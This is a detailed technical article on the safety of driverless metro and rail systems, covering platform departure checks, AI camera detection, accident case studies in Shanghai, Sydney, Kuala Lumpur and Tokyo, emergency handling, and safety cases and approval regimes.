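Stockholm has tried to act before a person reaches the track. In October 2021 its transport authority connected existing cameras at 14 of the metro's 100 stations to artificial intelligence software, which was first used to detect people entering the track area or standing right at the platform edge. A safety officer checks each alarm. If the officer confirms the risk, a traffic controller warns the train's driver, cuts the power and calls the emergency services.

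Fredin-Knutzén and colleagues compared these stations with the other 86, using quarterly counts of suicides and attempts from the start of 2010 to September 2022. The 14 stations had 55 cases in the 47 quarters before the change and two in the four quarters after it. The other stations had 108 cases before and 12 after. They estimated that the rate was about 70% lower than it would have been without the cameras, and found no sign that people had gone to neighbouring stations instead.

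The main weakness is the single year of follow-up. At the old rate, the 14 stations would have had between four and five cases in that year, and a simple calculation gives about a 15% chance of two or fewer by luck. The study's fuller models gave a lower chance, and its checks pointed in the same direction, but the researchers call it preliminary. They left later data out of the main analysis because wide press coverage of the cameras and other safety measures made the cause of any change unclear.

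By mid-2025 the authority had recorded 36 alarms after which staff slowed or stopped trains, or cut the power, and brought a person to safety. Some of those people might have come to no harm anyway. The cameras mainly missed people who jumped just before a train arrived, though in one case they failed because the picture was not sharp enough.

Stockholm's trains have drivers. An unattended line could use the same cameras, with the controller stopping the train directly, but the time the officer needs to check each alarm would still delay the stop and increase the risk to the person on the track.

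### Between stations

Away from platforms, a driverless line relies on tunnels, viaducts and fences. Some evidence for fencing comes from Victoria, Australia, where most of the railway is unfenced. According to *The effectiveness of installing trackside fencing in preventing railway suicides*, the state has about a quarter of Australia's population but more than 40% of its suicides by jumping or lying in front of a moving object, usually a train. Victoria also has a large suburban railway, so the missing fences may explain only part of the difference.

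The Office of Rail and Road wants the control centre of an unattended line to receive an alert, and the system to record the time, whenever someone uses a staff gate in the fence or another official way onto the track. Unattended running has to stop if controllers know or have good reason to suspect that somebody is on the track. A false alarm from a gate therefore interrupts the service until someone rules out an intruder.

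The railway's own equipment can be a hazard on the track even when the public is kept out. In July 2022, during construction, a 30-tonne trailer ran away from the entrance of a Sydney Metro tunnel at Sydenham and travelled more than 1.5 km. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, has brought charges against a contractor, according to its 2024–25 annual report.

As a last defence, many driverless trains carry a bar just ahead of the first wheels that applies the emergency brakes if it strikes something solid. At 80 km/h, the train then needs about 280 metres to stop. The bar cannot prevent the impact, but it can prevent a derailment or keep the train from dragging someone further.

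Under the British guidance, a train should also detect obstacles ahead where safety requires it and it is reasonably practicable. The detection range should increase with speed so that the train can brake in time. An operator with a tunnel and full-height platform doors can argue that forward detection is unnecessary because so little gets onto its track. That would be harder to argue for a line with open platforms that runs along an embankment.

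### How an unattended train leaves a platform

The departure rules in the British guidance show how the separate checks fit together.

1. **The train stops.** Its doors cannot open until it is in the right place, stationary and braked. If there are platform doors, they open and close with the train's.
2. **The doors close.** If anything blocks either set, they stop closing and open again. After a fixed number of attempts, the system alerts the control centre and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them.
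3. **The system checks the doors.** It needs proof that each train door and each platform door is closed, secured and clear. Until it has this, nobody may be able to make the train move, either automatically or by human intervention.
4. **It checks the gap and the track ahead.** At an open platform, it looks for obstacles along the whole length of the train. Where there are platform doors, it looks between them and the train.
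5. **It checks for alarms.** No emergency alarm may be outstanding.
6. **The train starts.** The signalling may already have given permission to leave, but the train cannot use it until all the checks have succeeded. In a typical design the brakes then release and the motors take over.
7. **The sensors keep watching.** They work until the whole train has left the platform. If one trips, the train makes an emergency stop and an alarm sounds in the control room.

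After such a stop, no other train may enter the platform until an authorised person has found and recorded the cause, the problem has been resolved, and the train's own checks have shown that it can move safely. Passengers can also use an alarm to stop a departing train while any part of it is still at the platform. If someone pulls a platform alarm when no train is there, the next train must enter slowly enough for its obstacle detector to stop it in time.

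Most of the protection comes from checks made before the train moves. Suppose a train accelerates at 1 m/s² and a sensor trips two seconds after it starts. If the motors keep pulling during the 1.5 seconds the equipment takes to respond, the train travels about 12 metres before it stops. A person whose coat is caught in a door would be dragged for most of that distance.

A door can also close and lock over something thin, such as a strap or a sleeve, and the switch will still report it closed. The British rules therefore require a separate check of the gap. In New York, sensors keep trains from moving unless the doors are fully closed, and the conductor has to lean out of a window in the middle of the train to make sure that everyone is clear, as Khalifeh (2026) reports in *NYC subway dragging death highlights an old school MTA failsafe*. On 28 September 2026, a 57-year-old man got caught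 while leaving an A train at Utica Avenue and was dragged to his death (Khalifeh, 2026). How he became caught was still under investigation days later. The death is not a reason to remove the conductor, but it shows that a final look along the train does not catch everything.

### The death on Shanghai's Line 15

Shanghai's fully automatic Line 15 opened in January 2021. *Optimization of Integrated Joint Commissioning Scheme for Shanghai Rail Transit Line 15* (Fan, 2022) describes how the line's builders tested its systems together. Chinese metros had mostly used test programmes meant for lines with drivers, so the builders had to develop one for automatic running.

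At about 4:30 pm on 22 January 2022, a platform door trapped an elderly woman as she got off a train at Qi'an Road station in Shanghai. Staff freed her, but she died despite treatment, according to Global Times' *Shanghai metro passenger dies after being caught in platform screen door* (2022). The operator announced her death three days later. It promised to cooperate with the investigation but gave no cause, according to Zhou's *Woman dies after incident at Shanghai metro* (2022).

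Neuvition's *How to Prevent the Subway Platform Screen Door Accidents?* (2022) gives a different account, in which the attempt to free her failed, the train left while staff were still trying to help, and she fell into the tunnel. Neuvition makes laser sensors that could detect a person in the gap, so it had a commercial interest in the accident. Neuvition also reports that China's transport ministry responded by calling for stronger management of metro operations.

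If the train did leave with the woman trapped, one of the departure checks must have failed, been missing or been bypassed. A bypass is plausible because metros commonly let staff isolate a faulty platform door, which removes it from the check so that trains can keep running. If staff isolate a door with a person caught in it, the system can confirm that all the other doors are closed and let the train leave. It is not known whether this happened at Qi'an Road.

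A sensor in the gap guards against this mistake only if it is independent of the door circuit and keeps working when a door is isolated. Staff at the door also need a way to hold the train themselves, such as an emergency stop button within reach.

### The open door in Sydney

Shortly after 8 am on 2 April 2025, a crowded driverless train in Sydney ran from Chatswood to Crows Nest with a door open. *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train* (O'Sullivan, 2025) reports that the control centre had tried and failed to fix the door remotely at Chatswood. During the trip, two staff members stood beside the open doorway while passengers held on to the rails.

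The equipment had detected the fault, but Sydney Metro's chief executive said that someone had overridden the door by hand without fully following the procedure, according to City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review*. The train ran with the door open for about two minutes, and the state's transport minister rejected suggestions that timetable pressure was to blame, as Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro safety faces scrutiny after open door incident* reports. The national regulator began looking into the incident, and the operator quickly tightened its rules on overrides.

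Tighter rules help only if staff follow them, and staff had not fully followed the existing procedure. The British guidance would require the equipment itself to prevent the departure. If a door opens while a train is moving, the guidance also requires the train to make an emergency stop and alert the control centre, and its electricity supply to be cut.

A train with a broken door cannot be left blocking a platform all day, which is the case for keeping some kind of override. It is safest to move the train empty. On 26 July 2026 a door failed to close properly on a train on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya Line. The operator sent the train to Taman Bahagia station, emptied it and took it out of service (Lye 2026, *Rapid KL withdraws train operating on Kelana Jaya Line after technical fault*). Nobody was hurt. Lye (2026) does not make clear whether the door was ajar on the way there.

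Emptying a crowded train at Chatswood in the morning peak would have delayed thousands of people. Operators who follow the British rule have to accept such delays in advance, because a controller is badly placed to make that decision while trains are queuing.

### Cameras and trained models on open track

On an ordinary main line, people use level crossings, trees fall and animals wander onto the rails. A driverless train would need to recognise all of these from a distance. Engineers usually propose cameras, often combined with laser or radar sensors, and software trained on many labelled pictures to identify obstacles such as people and fallen trees.

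A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop. If its camera covers ten degrees with a picture 4,000 pixels wide, a person at that distance is about eight pixels across. On a curve, the person may not be in the picture at all. A driver cannot stop in time there either, so it is fairer to compare the camera with a driver than with perfect sight.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. The example line with 50 trains runs 950 train-hours a day. If the detector on each train processes ten pictures a second, that makes about 34 million pictures a day, and one false alarm per million would cause 34 emergency stops a day. Designers can require five pictures in a row to agree before the train brakes, but at 80 km/h the train travels another 11 metres in that half second.

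This compromise went wrong on the road in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also held back emergency braking and left the operator to step in, but the car did not alert her, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, draws lessons from the crash for autonomous trains and argues that the NTSB should also have counted the trained model's failure. Investigators did not establish whether gaps in the training data contributed.

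Models have improved a lot since 2018, and a current one may well spot a distant person more reliably than a tired driver. It is harder to prove how often it would miss someone. The methods for SIL 4 software start from a written requirement, which engineers trace through the design and the code. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a person looks like, so there is no such requirement to trace. Formal proof has the same limit. It can show that the train brakes whenever the model detects a person, but not that the model detects every person. Running three copies of the model does not help, since all three will miss the same person. Appicharla therefore argues that the usual methods of defining, checking and testing a system need to change for artificial intelligence.

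Testing could replace some of this evidence, but a line in service meets too few obstacles to provide it in a reasonable time. Suppose a train on an open line meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. To keep collisions below one in 100 million hours, the highest rate SIL 4 allows, the detector may miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and the example line would take more than 860 years to reach that number. Engineers can stage or simulate encounters instead, but they have to show that the tests include enough of the rare cases, such as a child in a dark coat lying on wet ballast.

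Supporters of these detectors can answer that human drivers have no SIL. If the aim is only to match a driver who misses one obstacle in 100, about 300 encounters are enough to show this. The British comparison with human drivers supports this approach, but operators there must also meet the ALARP test. Main-line railways have not settled which standard should apply.

A closed track makes the problem much smaller. If fences, tunnels and platform doors let a dangerous obstacle through only once in ten million hours, a detector that catches nine in ten is enough to meet the same SIL 4 limit. About 30 encounters would show that the detector catches that many. Most of the safety then comes from walls and doors, which engineers can inspect and which don't have to distinguish a person from a shadow.

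Railways can also use trained models where a mistake does less harm. In Stockholm the cameras are fixed, the background hardly changes and a person checks each alarm. If the software misses something, passengers are no worse off than before it was installed, so the authority did not have to prove a miss rate before switching it on. In late 2024 the International Union of Railways and five large European infrastructure managers started a project, AI4SAFEBEHAVE, to monitor behaviour for the same purpose. Low speed also helps, because a train at 20 km/h can stop in about 24 metres. Under the British guidance, empty trains therefore check a line after a closure at a speed that lets them stop short of anything they detect.

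The first plans for driverless high-speed trains also use closed track. According to Suzuki, JR East, a Japanese railway company, plans to run empty trains unattended over the 5.1 km between Niigata station and its depot from the 2029 financial year. Passenger trains between Tokyo and Niigata would follow at GoA3 in the mid-2030s. The line is fenced and has no level crossings, so in this respect it is more like a metro than an ordinary main line.

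## Handling failures and emergencies with no staff on the train

Platform doors, fences and sensors prevent many emergencies, but passengers still fall ill, equipment overheats and trains break down between stations. On a GoA4 line, the first railway worker to learn of the problem is usually a controller several kilometres away. The controller has to find out what has happened, reassure the passengers, keep other trains clear and send help.

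### What the controller can see and do

With no guard to smell smoke, hear shouting or walk along the train, a controller relies on alarms, cameras, an intercom and passengers' reports. In its 2024 rules for unattended trains, Britain's Office of Rail and Road requires a two-way voice link to every car, which passengers should be able to start. The train has to monitor the link and report a failure in any car to the control centre. When an alarm goes off, the relevant camera pictures should appear on the controller's screen automatically. In Vienna, Senk also lists the need for enough control-centre staff and reliable contact with colleagues out on the line.

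The number of staff needed is hard to judge, because a sick passenger occupies one controller, while a power failure can stop every train at once. When an earthquake stopped Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner in 2021, three controllers were on duty and 11 trains were on the line, five of them between stations, according to *鉄道事故調査報告書*, the Japan Transport Safety Board's (2023) report on a derailment that night. With drivers, each train would have had someone on board to look after the passengers.

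### A passenger pulls the emergency handle

Suppose a passenger pulls the handle halfway between two stations 1.2 km apart because someone has collapsed. The train alerts the controller and keeps moving. The controller asks over the intercom what is wrong, then directs the train to the next station, as the British rules allow. At an average of 40 km/h, the remaining 600 metres take less than a minute. The controller can call an ambulance while the train is moving, and station staff can be waiting on the platform.

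If the train stopped in the tunnel instead, the controller would have to halt other trains, cut the power and send someone in on foot. At 3 km/h, the walk alone would take 12 minutes. Help therefore usually arrives much sooner if the train keeps going.

Keeping a train moving is the wrong choice when the movement itself is dangerous, so the British rules require a train to brake automatically if it derails or a door opens.

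Sudden stops can also injure passengers. On 4 June 2026, an automatic safety system abruptly stopped a train near Dang Wangi station in Kuala Lumpur. A passenger lost his balance and his water bottle shattered a glass panel, injuring five people, according to AsiaOne's *KL LRT glass panel shattered by passenger's bottle after abrupt stop* (2026).

The British regulator lets operators set their own procedures for handling a passenger alarm between stations, so what staff record may vary. But when an obstacle detector or an open door has stopped the train, the regulator requires an authorised person to record the cause and how it was resolved before the train moves again, as it does for the platform sensors. The record helps investigators later, and writing it makes a controller think before pressing reset.

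### Smoke in a tunnel

When a fire alarm goes off on an unattended train, the controller receives an alert and camera images from the train. What the controller does next depends on whether the fire is on the train or ahead of it.

If the fire is on the train, the next station is usually the best place to go. If 800 passengers had to leave through a single door at the end of the train, one every second, the last would get out after more than 13 minutes and might still have to walk 600 metres through smoke. Through 24 doors at a platform, they could all get out in about half a minute. Firefighters can also reach a platform more easily than the middle of a tunnel. The British rules require a plan for prompt evacuation and the most effective escape, but they do not order the train to run on. The controller also has to prepare for an evacuation in the tunnel, because a fire can damage the cables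 that keep a train moving.

If the fire is in the tunnel or at the station ahead, the train should normally stay away. An unattended train may enter a place with a known fire only if an authorised person allows it. That person must first record the suspected cause of the fire, and also that it poses no risk to the train and its passengers and that the train can safely continue past it or through the smoke.

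When trains run every two minutes, controllers have very little time to investigate before the next train arrives, so it is safer to hold trains at platforms first and investigate afterwards. A train that has already left is harder to protect, because sending it back may require another train behind it to reverse first.

### A train stalls without power

When the power fails, the controller first decides whether to wait. Batteries must keep the voice link working for the longest delay the operator can foresee. If the operator's plan allows three hours to reach a train, the link must last that long.

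After power returns, the train must not move until it has confirmed that it is in a safe condition. If it cannot confirm this within a set time, the controller must treat it as failed and start the recovery procedure. Without this limit, controllers could keep resetting the train in the hope that the next attempt will work.

A power fault does not always lead to an evacuation. On 19 August 2026, Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya Line had delays after a suspected power fault at Putra Heights (Paul Tan's Automotive News, *LRT Kelana Jaya Line faced power disruption at Putra Heights this morning*, 2026). The operator changed how it drove trains as a precaution, and the problem was over the same morning.

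Under the British rules, if a train is stuck, the controller can either activate a "limp home" mode, in which the train moves with reduced capability, or make the track safe so that staff can walk to the train. The operator must already have an evacuation plan for every part of the line, with timings and arrangements for talking to passengers. The plan must be at least as effective as having staff on board at keeping control and getting people out promptly. The regulator sets no time limit, so how long passengers wait for help can vary a great deal between lines.

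Passengers are usually safer staying on the train unless the train itself is in danger, because the track may have live electrical equipment and moving trains. But a controller cannot physically stop someone from using an emergency door release. An open door cuts the electricity and halts other trains nearby, so one impatient passenger can turn a ten-minute delay into a much longer one. Regular announcements are the simplest way to prevent this.

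If controllers let passengers out between stations, they should normally open the doors on the less dangerous side, and only after making sure the train cannot move by itself. Once staff have cleared the line and declared it fit, the first unattended train can run at low speed to check it.

### Slippery rails

Rain, leaves or oil can reduce the grip between wheel and rail. The British rules require the operator to have procedures for running trains and informing passengers from when the system detects this and alerts the controllers until the grip improves.

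Controllers can respond to poor grip by lowering the speed. If a train's braking rate halves from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s², its braking distance from 80 km/h doubles from 247 to 494 metres. To stop within the original distance, it could travel at no more than about 57 km/h. Washington's operators switch to manual driving in bad weather, but an unattended line has no driver to take over.

### How many staff to keep near the trains

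London's Docklands Light Railway keeps a member of staff on every train, while Vienna's plans rely on staff who patrol the line. On the example line, with 50 trains running 19 hours a day, an attendant on every train would take 950 staff hours a day. Ten patrolling staff would take 190, but only one train in five would have somebody on board when it broke down. If the whole line had stopped, staff would have to reach the other trains on foot along the track or by road.

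An operator with no patrols depends on station staff. That may be enough where stations are close together and always staffed, but a power failure can strand more trains than there are people to send.

### Moving the failed train

After passengers have left, the British rules allow three ways to recover the train.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A driver uses a console on the train | A trained person who can reach the train | The driver may mistake the train's position or direction |
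| A controller drives it remotely | A clear view from cameras and a working link | It fails if the link or the train's control equipment is what broke |
| Another train pushes or pulls it | A second train, and a camera or an assistant if the driver cannot see ahead | It takes time and puts another train near the failed one |

The operator also has to set a maximum speed for the first two methods. Remote driving is usually the quickest to arrange, but a person on the train can check things that cameras miss. Both methods take the train out of normal automatic operation, so safety may depend on procedures that staff rarely use.

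### The collision in Kuala Lumpur, 2021

On 24 May 2021, an empty train that a staff member was driving manually collided with an automatic passenger train on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya Line. *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen, 2021) describes most of the sequence of events.

Train 40 had two on-board communication units, which let the control centre track and command it. At 6:26 pm one of them failed. The operator emptied the train and sent it towards the depot in automatic mode, using the other unit. At 8:13 pm that unit failed too, and the train's fail-safe design stopped it in the tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations.

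Controllers sent a driver to reset the units and take Train 40 south to Dang Wangi, where it could return to automatic control. Meanwhile, they held Train 81, which had 213 passengers, at KLCC and manually reserved the route to protect Train 40. The driver mistakenly took Train 40 north towards KLCC. According to Malay Mail (2021), controllers released Train 81 after about ten minutes without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back under automatic control. The trains collided at 8:33 pm, 20 minutes after Train 40 had stopped.

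Nobody died, but the injury counts differ. The operator reported 64 people in hospital, six in critical condition, 15 semi-critical and 43 less seriously hurt, according to The Vibes (2021). The Malaysian Insight gives 47 people who needed hospital treatment and 166 with minor injuries, a total of 213, which would mean that every passenger on Train 81 was hurt.

The day after the collision, the transport minister blamed the negligence of Train 40's driver, as The Star's *LRT train mishap* (2021) reported. After two weeks, an investigation committee led by the ministry's top civil servant found that both the driver and the controllers had missed critical procedures. The driver had not reported the numbers of the track sections he passed, which would have revealed his direction, and the controllers had not asked for them. Conditions in the tunnel may have made the numbers hard to identify.

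The committee found no fault with the maintenance, and the minister called the failure of both units a coincidence. The committee's chairman said there should have been a checklist, according to MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* (2021). The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures* (2021) also lists weaknesses in the drivers' procedures among the findings. The first explanation, that one driver was negligent, therefore looks much too narrow.

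The driver and the controllers were supposed to check each other, but the controllers' check depended on the driver's report, so one omission could make both checks fail. Axle counters, which many CBTC lines keep as a backup, could have shown that Train 40 was moving towards KLCC.

Astro Awani reports that the committee made 23 recommendations, five of them due within three months. These included two drivers on trains driven manually in tunnels, one acting as a safety officer, plus stronger torches, a checklist and audits of the track markers. Longer-term measures included practising procedures in simulations and improving electronic tracking of trains that lose contact.

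The tracking improvement probably matters most, because it does not rely on anyone in the tunnel. A second driver may catch a mistake but has to read the same signs in the same poor conditions. The British rules for driving a failed train by hand cover the driver's competence and view and the train's speed, but not confirming its direction. A low speed would make a collision less severe but would not prevent it.

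Malaysia's public transport agency also investigated and sent its report to the Attorney-General's Chambers in April 2022 for a decision on the next step, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Probe on train collision completed, AGC to decide next step, says Wee* (2022).

### Two earlier accidents on the Docklands

Thirty years earlier, a similar mix of manual and automatic running had preceded a collision in London. At about 7:20 am on 22 April 1991, a Docklands train from Stratford struck the side of the leading coach of another from Tower Gateway at the junction north of West India Quay. The Tower Gateway train was under manual control because trackside equipment at Westferry had failed. The minister told Parliament three days later that the collision was at low speed and caused no serious injuries (Hansard, 1991).

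The cause was still unknown then, so the accident is weaker evidence about manual driving than the one in Kuala Lumpur. The railway nevertheless added controls to its procedure for emergency manual operation while it investigated.

On 10 March 2009 a Docklands train derailed near the same station, an accident that British investigators examined in *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010). The automatic signalling had failed, and a member of staff was driving at low speed on a controller's radio instructions when the train ran through points set for another track.

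### The Nippori-Toneri derailment, 2021

Trains on Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner, a people mover, run between side rails on a concrete viaduct. At 22:41 on 7 October 2021, a magnitude 5.9 earthquake struck just after a train with 29 passengers had left Toneri-koen station.

The shaking made the viaduct and the train rock at about the same frequency, roughly once a second, so the rocking grew. Small wheels that guide the first car through junctions rose and landed on top of the side rail, which broke loose. The car drifted to the right, and its front running wheels dropped off the track at the next junction. Eight passengers were injured, mostly when the movement threw them against seats, doors and the floor.

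The train had travelled only about 169 metres, but its passengers were still on board more than half an hour later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:41 | A controller stops all the trains. The power goes off automatically. |
| 22:48 | A passenger reports over the intercom that somebody is bleeding from the head. The controller promises to move the train to the next station. |
| 22:53 | Controllers have the power switched back on. The first attempt fails, but three seconds later the system reconnects the section from another substation. |
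| 22:55 | The passenger mentions sparks. |
| 22:56 | An electrical fault cuts the power again. |
| 22:57 | A passenger reports smoke in the train. The controller sends two staff from Toneri-koen station. |
| 23:13 | They reach the train and find that it has derailed. |
| 23:19 | The control centre tells them that the power is off along the escape route. |
| 23:27 | They are leading passengers out, and an ambulance crew has arrived. |

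Help arrived 32 minutes after the derailment, but only 16 minutes after staff were ordered to go. If the controllers had sent staff when they first heard about the head injury, help would probably have arrived around 23:04.

The controllers did not know that the train had derailed. It had no security cameras inside, and the link to its track camera had apparently failed at Toneri-koen. But a passenger in the third car saw that the front car was pointing in an odd direction, and heard another passenger ask whether the train should really move after the sparks. If the controllers had asked passengers whether the train was still straight, they might have learned of the derailment before the power came back on. A derailment detector, which the British rules require on unattended trains, could also have warned the controllers.

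The operator's manual required staff to evacuate passengers immediately after an earthquake this strong, because inspecting the line would take more than ten minutes, but it did not explain how to evacuate them. The Safety Board recommended that the operator write down a method that put passengers' safety first, and that it check every train and the whole line before restoring power. The Board also wanted cameras inside trains, so that controllers could see injured passengers and guide people out sooner. Ishida and Ogawa (2024), themselves Safety Board investigators, stress in *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* that evacuation procedures for trains without a driver or crew need to be arranged in advance.

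The power rule would make passengers on stranded trains wait longer. That night, controllers moved other stranded trains to stations one at a time, at no more than 5 km/h, while watching cameras. Under the new rule, they would first have to wait for an inspection of the 9.7 km line, and staff would probably have to walk to every train between stations. The Board accepted longer waits to avoid powering a damaged train with people inside. Better cameras and derailment detectors could shorten the inspection, but staff would still have to check the track for damage.

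On 12 October, Communist members of Tokyo's assembly demanded that the operator staff its trains and stations, because injured passengers had not received proper first aid. Japan Press Weekly (2021) reported the demand and described all the stations as unstaffed, but the Safety Board recorded two people working at Toneri-koen. An attendant on the train could have given first aid and reported the derailment at once, unless the shaking had injured the attendant too. The Board recommended better procedures and equipment rather than a permanent crew.

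It also calculated that the train would have stopped about 40 metres earlier, probably before the junction, if the earthquake warning had triggered the emergency stop automatically instead of a controller pressing a button. The operator has since automated this stop. According to the plan it sent the Board in May 2025, the operator revised its manual in March 2023 and holds drills based on the new version. Extra guide plates to keep a rocking train on the track are due by March 2027, and dampers on the viaduct by March 2029.

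## Testing, independent assessment and permission to open

Different companies supply the control software, the platform doors and the emergency plans for a driverless line, often years apart. Before the line opens, somebody has to combine their safety evidence, test the finished railway and convince an outsider that nothing is missing.

### The parts of a safety case

The 2018 edition of EN 50129 divides a safety case into six parts. *EN 50129:2018（IEC 62425:2007） セーフティケースについて*, a Japanese summary, notes that suppliers, railways and government bodies all use the document to check safety. The last column below shows what each part might contain for the doors of a driverless train.

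| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | The equipment, its version and its boundaries | The door controller on one type of train, with one version of the software |
| 2. Quality management report | Evidence that the team worked in an orderly way | Inspection records for every controller the factory built |
| 3. Safety management report | Evidence that the team carried out its safety plan | The log entry for a train moving with a door open, and who checked the solution |
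| 4. Technical safety report | The reasons why the design is safe, even when parts fail | Analysis of the door circuit, and results of tests with each door held open |
| 5. Related safety cases | Other cases on which this one relies, with their conditions | The case for the brakes |
| 6. Conclusion | The claim, with its conditions and any open points | The doors meet their SIL if staff test the edge sensors every week |

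The fourth part is usually the longest. According to the trade article *Europe’s EN 50129*, it contains the hazard analyses, the studies of how components fail, the test reports and the calculations.

The fifth part lets suppliers reuse their work. A company writes one case for a door controller it sells everywhere, a second for using the controller on metros in general, and a third for a particular line. Only the third covers that line's platforms, trains and staff. CRR, the Irish railway regulator, therefore accepts only this third kind, the case for the specific application, as support for an authorisation.

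Safety cases also have drawbacks. Any later change to the equipment means revising the safety case and having it assessed again, so a supplier may put off a small improvement. Near the opening date, project teams may also start fitting the safety work to the document's deadline, when the deadline should depend on the work.

CENELEC wrote EN 50129 for safety authorities as well as suppliers, but the standard does not define an approval process. Each country decides who reviews the safety case and what happens if it is weak.

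### What the independent assessor does

The independent safety assessor is a body separate from the supplier and the operator that judges whether the safety case holds. Assessors do best when they start early, because a missing analysis is easier to add then. They begin by reviewing the safety plan. During the design they visit the supplier, check that the people in each role are qualified and independent enough for the safety integrity level (SIL), and watch some of the tests. At the end they write a report that lists their findings by seriousness and gives an opinion on whether the line is ready.

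Much of the assessor's work is tracing individual hazards through the documents. If the hazard is a person caught between the train and the platform doors, the assessor would look for the entry in the hazard log, the requirement for a sensor in the gap, the part of the design that meets that requirement, the test of the sensor and the maintenance task that keeps it working. The assessor records a finding if any of these is missing or does not connect to the others.

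Assessors cannot follow every hazard this way. Suppose a log has 400 entries and the team closed four wrongly. An assessor who checked 40 at random would have about a one in three chance of finding any of the four. Assessors therefore start with the hazards that could kill many people and with anything new in the design.

The assessor also depends on others to act on its warnings. Hong Kong's assessor warned the operator about the software before the 2019 test collision, but had no say over the night exercises.

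### Closing the hazards

Every entry in the hazard log must be resolved before passengers board, ideally with evidence that the design controls the hazard, such as a test report. Where the supplier has passed a hazard on through a formal condition, the operator has to assign someone to carry out that condition. For example, a condition to test a sensor weekly has no effect until it appears in the maintenance schedule.

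Some hazards are still unresolved when everything else is ready. The operator can then delay the opening or restrict the service so that the hazard cannot cause harm. If the gap sensors at one curved platform keep failing their tests, for example, the operator could post an employee there with a button that holds the train, or run trains through without stopping. BART opened under such a restriction in 1972.

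Restrictions work best when equipment enforces them. A speed limit in the control system applies to every train, whereas an instruction to staff depends on someone remembering it months later. A line that opens with many such instructions in effect gives part of the driver's job back to people, who are further from the train than a driver would be.

### The tests, in order

Sydney's Southwest Metro, which opened on 30 October 2026, is a recent example of the whole sequence. The project converted 13 km of a suburban line from trains with drivers to driverless trains, which required closing the line fully in September 2024, according to Inner West Council's *Sydney Metro*.

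Testing of a driverless line starts in the factory. Engineers connect the real control computers to a simulator and feed them train movements along with deliberate faults, such as a lost radio message. This lets them safely run tests that would be dangerous with real trains and correct mistakes cheaply. But the simulator can reproduce only what its makers know about the line.

Tests on the track begin with one train. Engineers compare its calculated position with its true one, measure its braking and check that its doors line up with those on the platform. In Sydney, the first metro train moved onto the converted line in April 2025. By February 2026, one train was running with 106 containers holding 115,500 litres of water, according to Sydney Metro's *Southwest Metro reaches major testing milestone* (2026). The water represented the weight of 1,540 passengers at 75 kg each. A full train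 is harder to stop than an empty one, so these runs check the braking rate used by the train protection system.

Integration tests then check that the systems work together. In Sydney, up to six trains took part from March 2026, according to the NSW Government's *Simulated passenger testing brings SW Metro a step closer*. In such tests, engineers might cut the power while a train stands at a platform, then check that the train doors, platform doors, ventilation and controllers' screens respond correctly. Until the next stage, an operator rode on every test train to make sure it moved safely, according to Sydney Metro's *Southwest Metro enters trial running*.

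Trial running is a rehearsal of the full service without passengers, using the staff, timetable and control centre that the line will have when it opens. Sydney's lasted five weeks and covered more than 130 scenarios, according to Sydney Metro's *Southwest Metro completes trial running phase* (2026). In the largest exercise, which took more than a year to plan, a train with a simulated fire came to a controlled stop near Bankstown station, and emergency services helped about 300 volunteers get out.

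The project also had to complete 9,000 hours and 30,000 km of testing. On 1 September, after trial running had ended, it had completed more than 5,800 hours and 24,235 km. The operator still had to adjust the mechanical gap fillers on the platforms and finish the documents for the regulator's assessment, which comes before formal accreditation. Passengers boarded 59 days later, according to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026).

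The last 59 days contained only 1,416 hours, so the 3,200 test hours counted in them must include several trains or tests running at once. The average speed up to September was about 4 km/h, so trains stood still for much of the time. Even 9,000 hours without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than once in 3,000 hours, far short of what SIL 4 requires. The tests can, however, show that the parts work together and that staff know their jobs.

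Honolulu's 2025 extension of its driverless line had to go through 26 operating scenarios and reach an average availability of 98.5% over a rolling 30 days, according to the Honolulu Authority for Rapid Transportation. Because the target was an average, a line could just pass with 99.5% on 29 days and 70% on the other. The trial used trains in passenger service, which let everyone off at the old terminus and continued empty over the new section. It began on 26 July, and the extension opened on 16 October, as Hawaii Public Radio (2025) reported. The line's first section had needed 66 test cases for its safety certification.

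Meeting a reliability target also makes an unattended line safer, because with fewer breakdowns staff have to recover trains by hand less often. But a high reliability score does not show that the line is safe, because some dangerous faults cause no delays. For example, a door sensor that always reported "closed" could let a train leave on time with a door open.

### Who gives permission

The five countries below divide the decision in different ways.

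| Country | Who decides | Main legal basis | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The operator, which itself needs certification from the Office of Rail and Road | Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 | An independent competent person |
| Germany | The technical supervisory authority of the federal state | Passenger Transport Act and the tramway regulations known as BOStrab | The authority, with help from outside experts |
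| France | The prefect, who represents the central government locally | 2017 decree on the safety of guided public transport | An approved assessor and the state's technical service, STRMTG |
| Japan | The transport minister | Railway Business Act, or the Tramways Act for many lines above public roads | The ministry |
| United States | Usually the transit operator, under a state oversight agency | Federal rule 49 CFR 674 and state rules | The state agency's staff |

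Britain has moved furthest from the procedure used to open the Docklands Light Railway, in which government inspectors approved the plans and the works. The Office of Rail and Road now certifies that a metro operator has a sound system for managing safety, instead of approving each new line as its predecessors did. It can still stop a dangerous operation. An operator introducing new trains or equipment that could add a significant risk has to appoint an independent competent person to verify them. The 2006 regulations also require a risk assessment, and the regulator expects a comprehensive one for any move to GoA2 or above.

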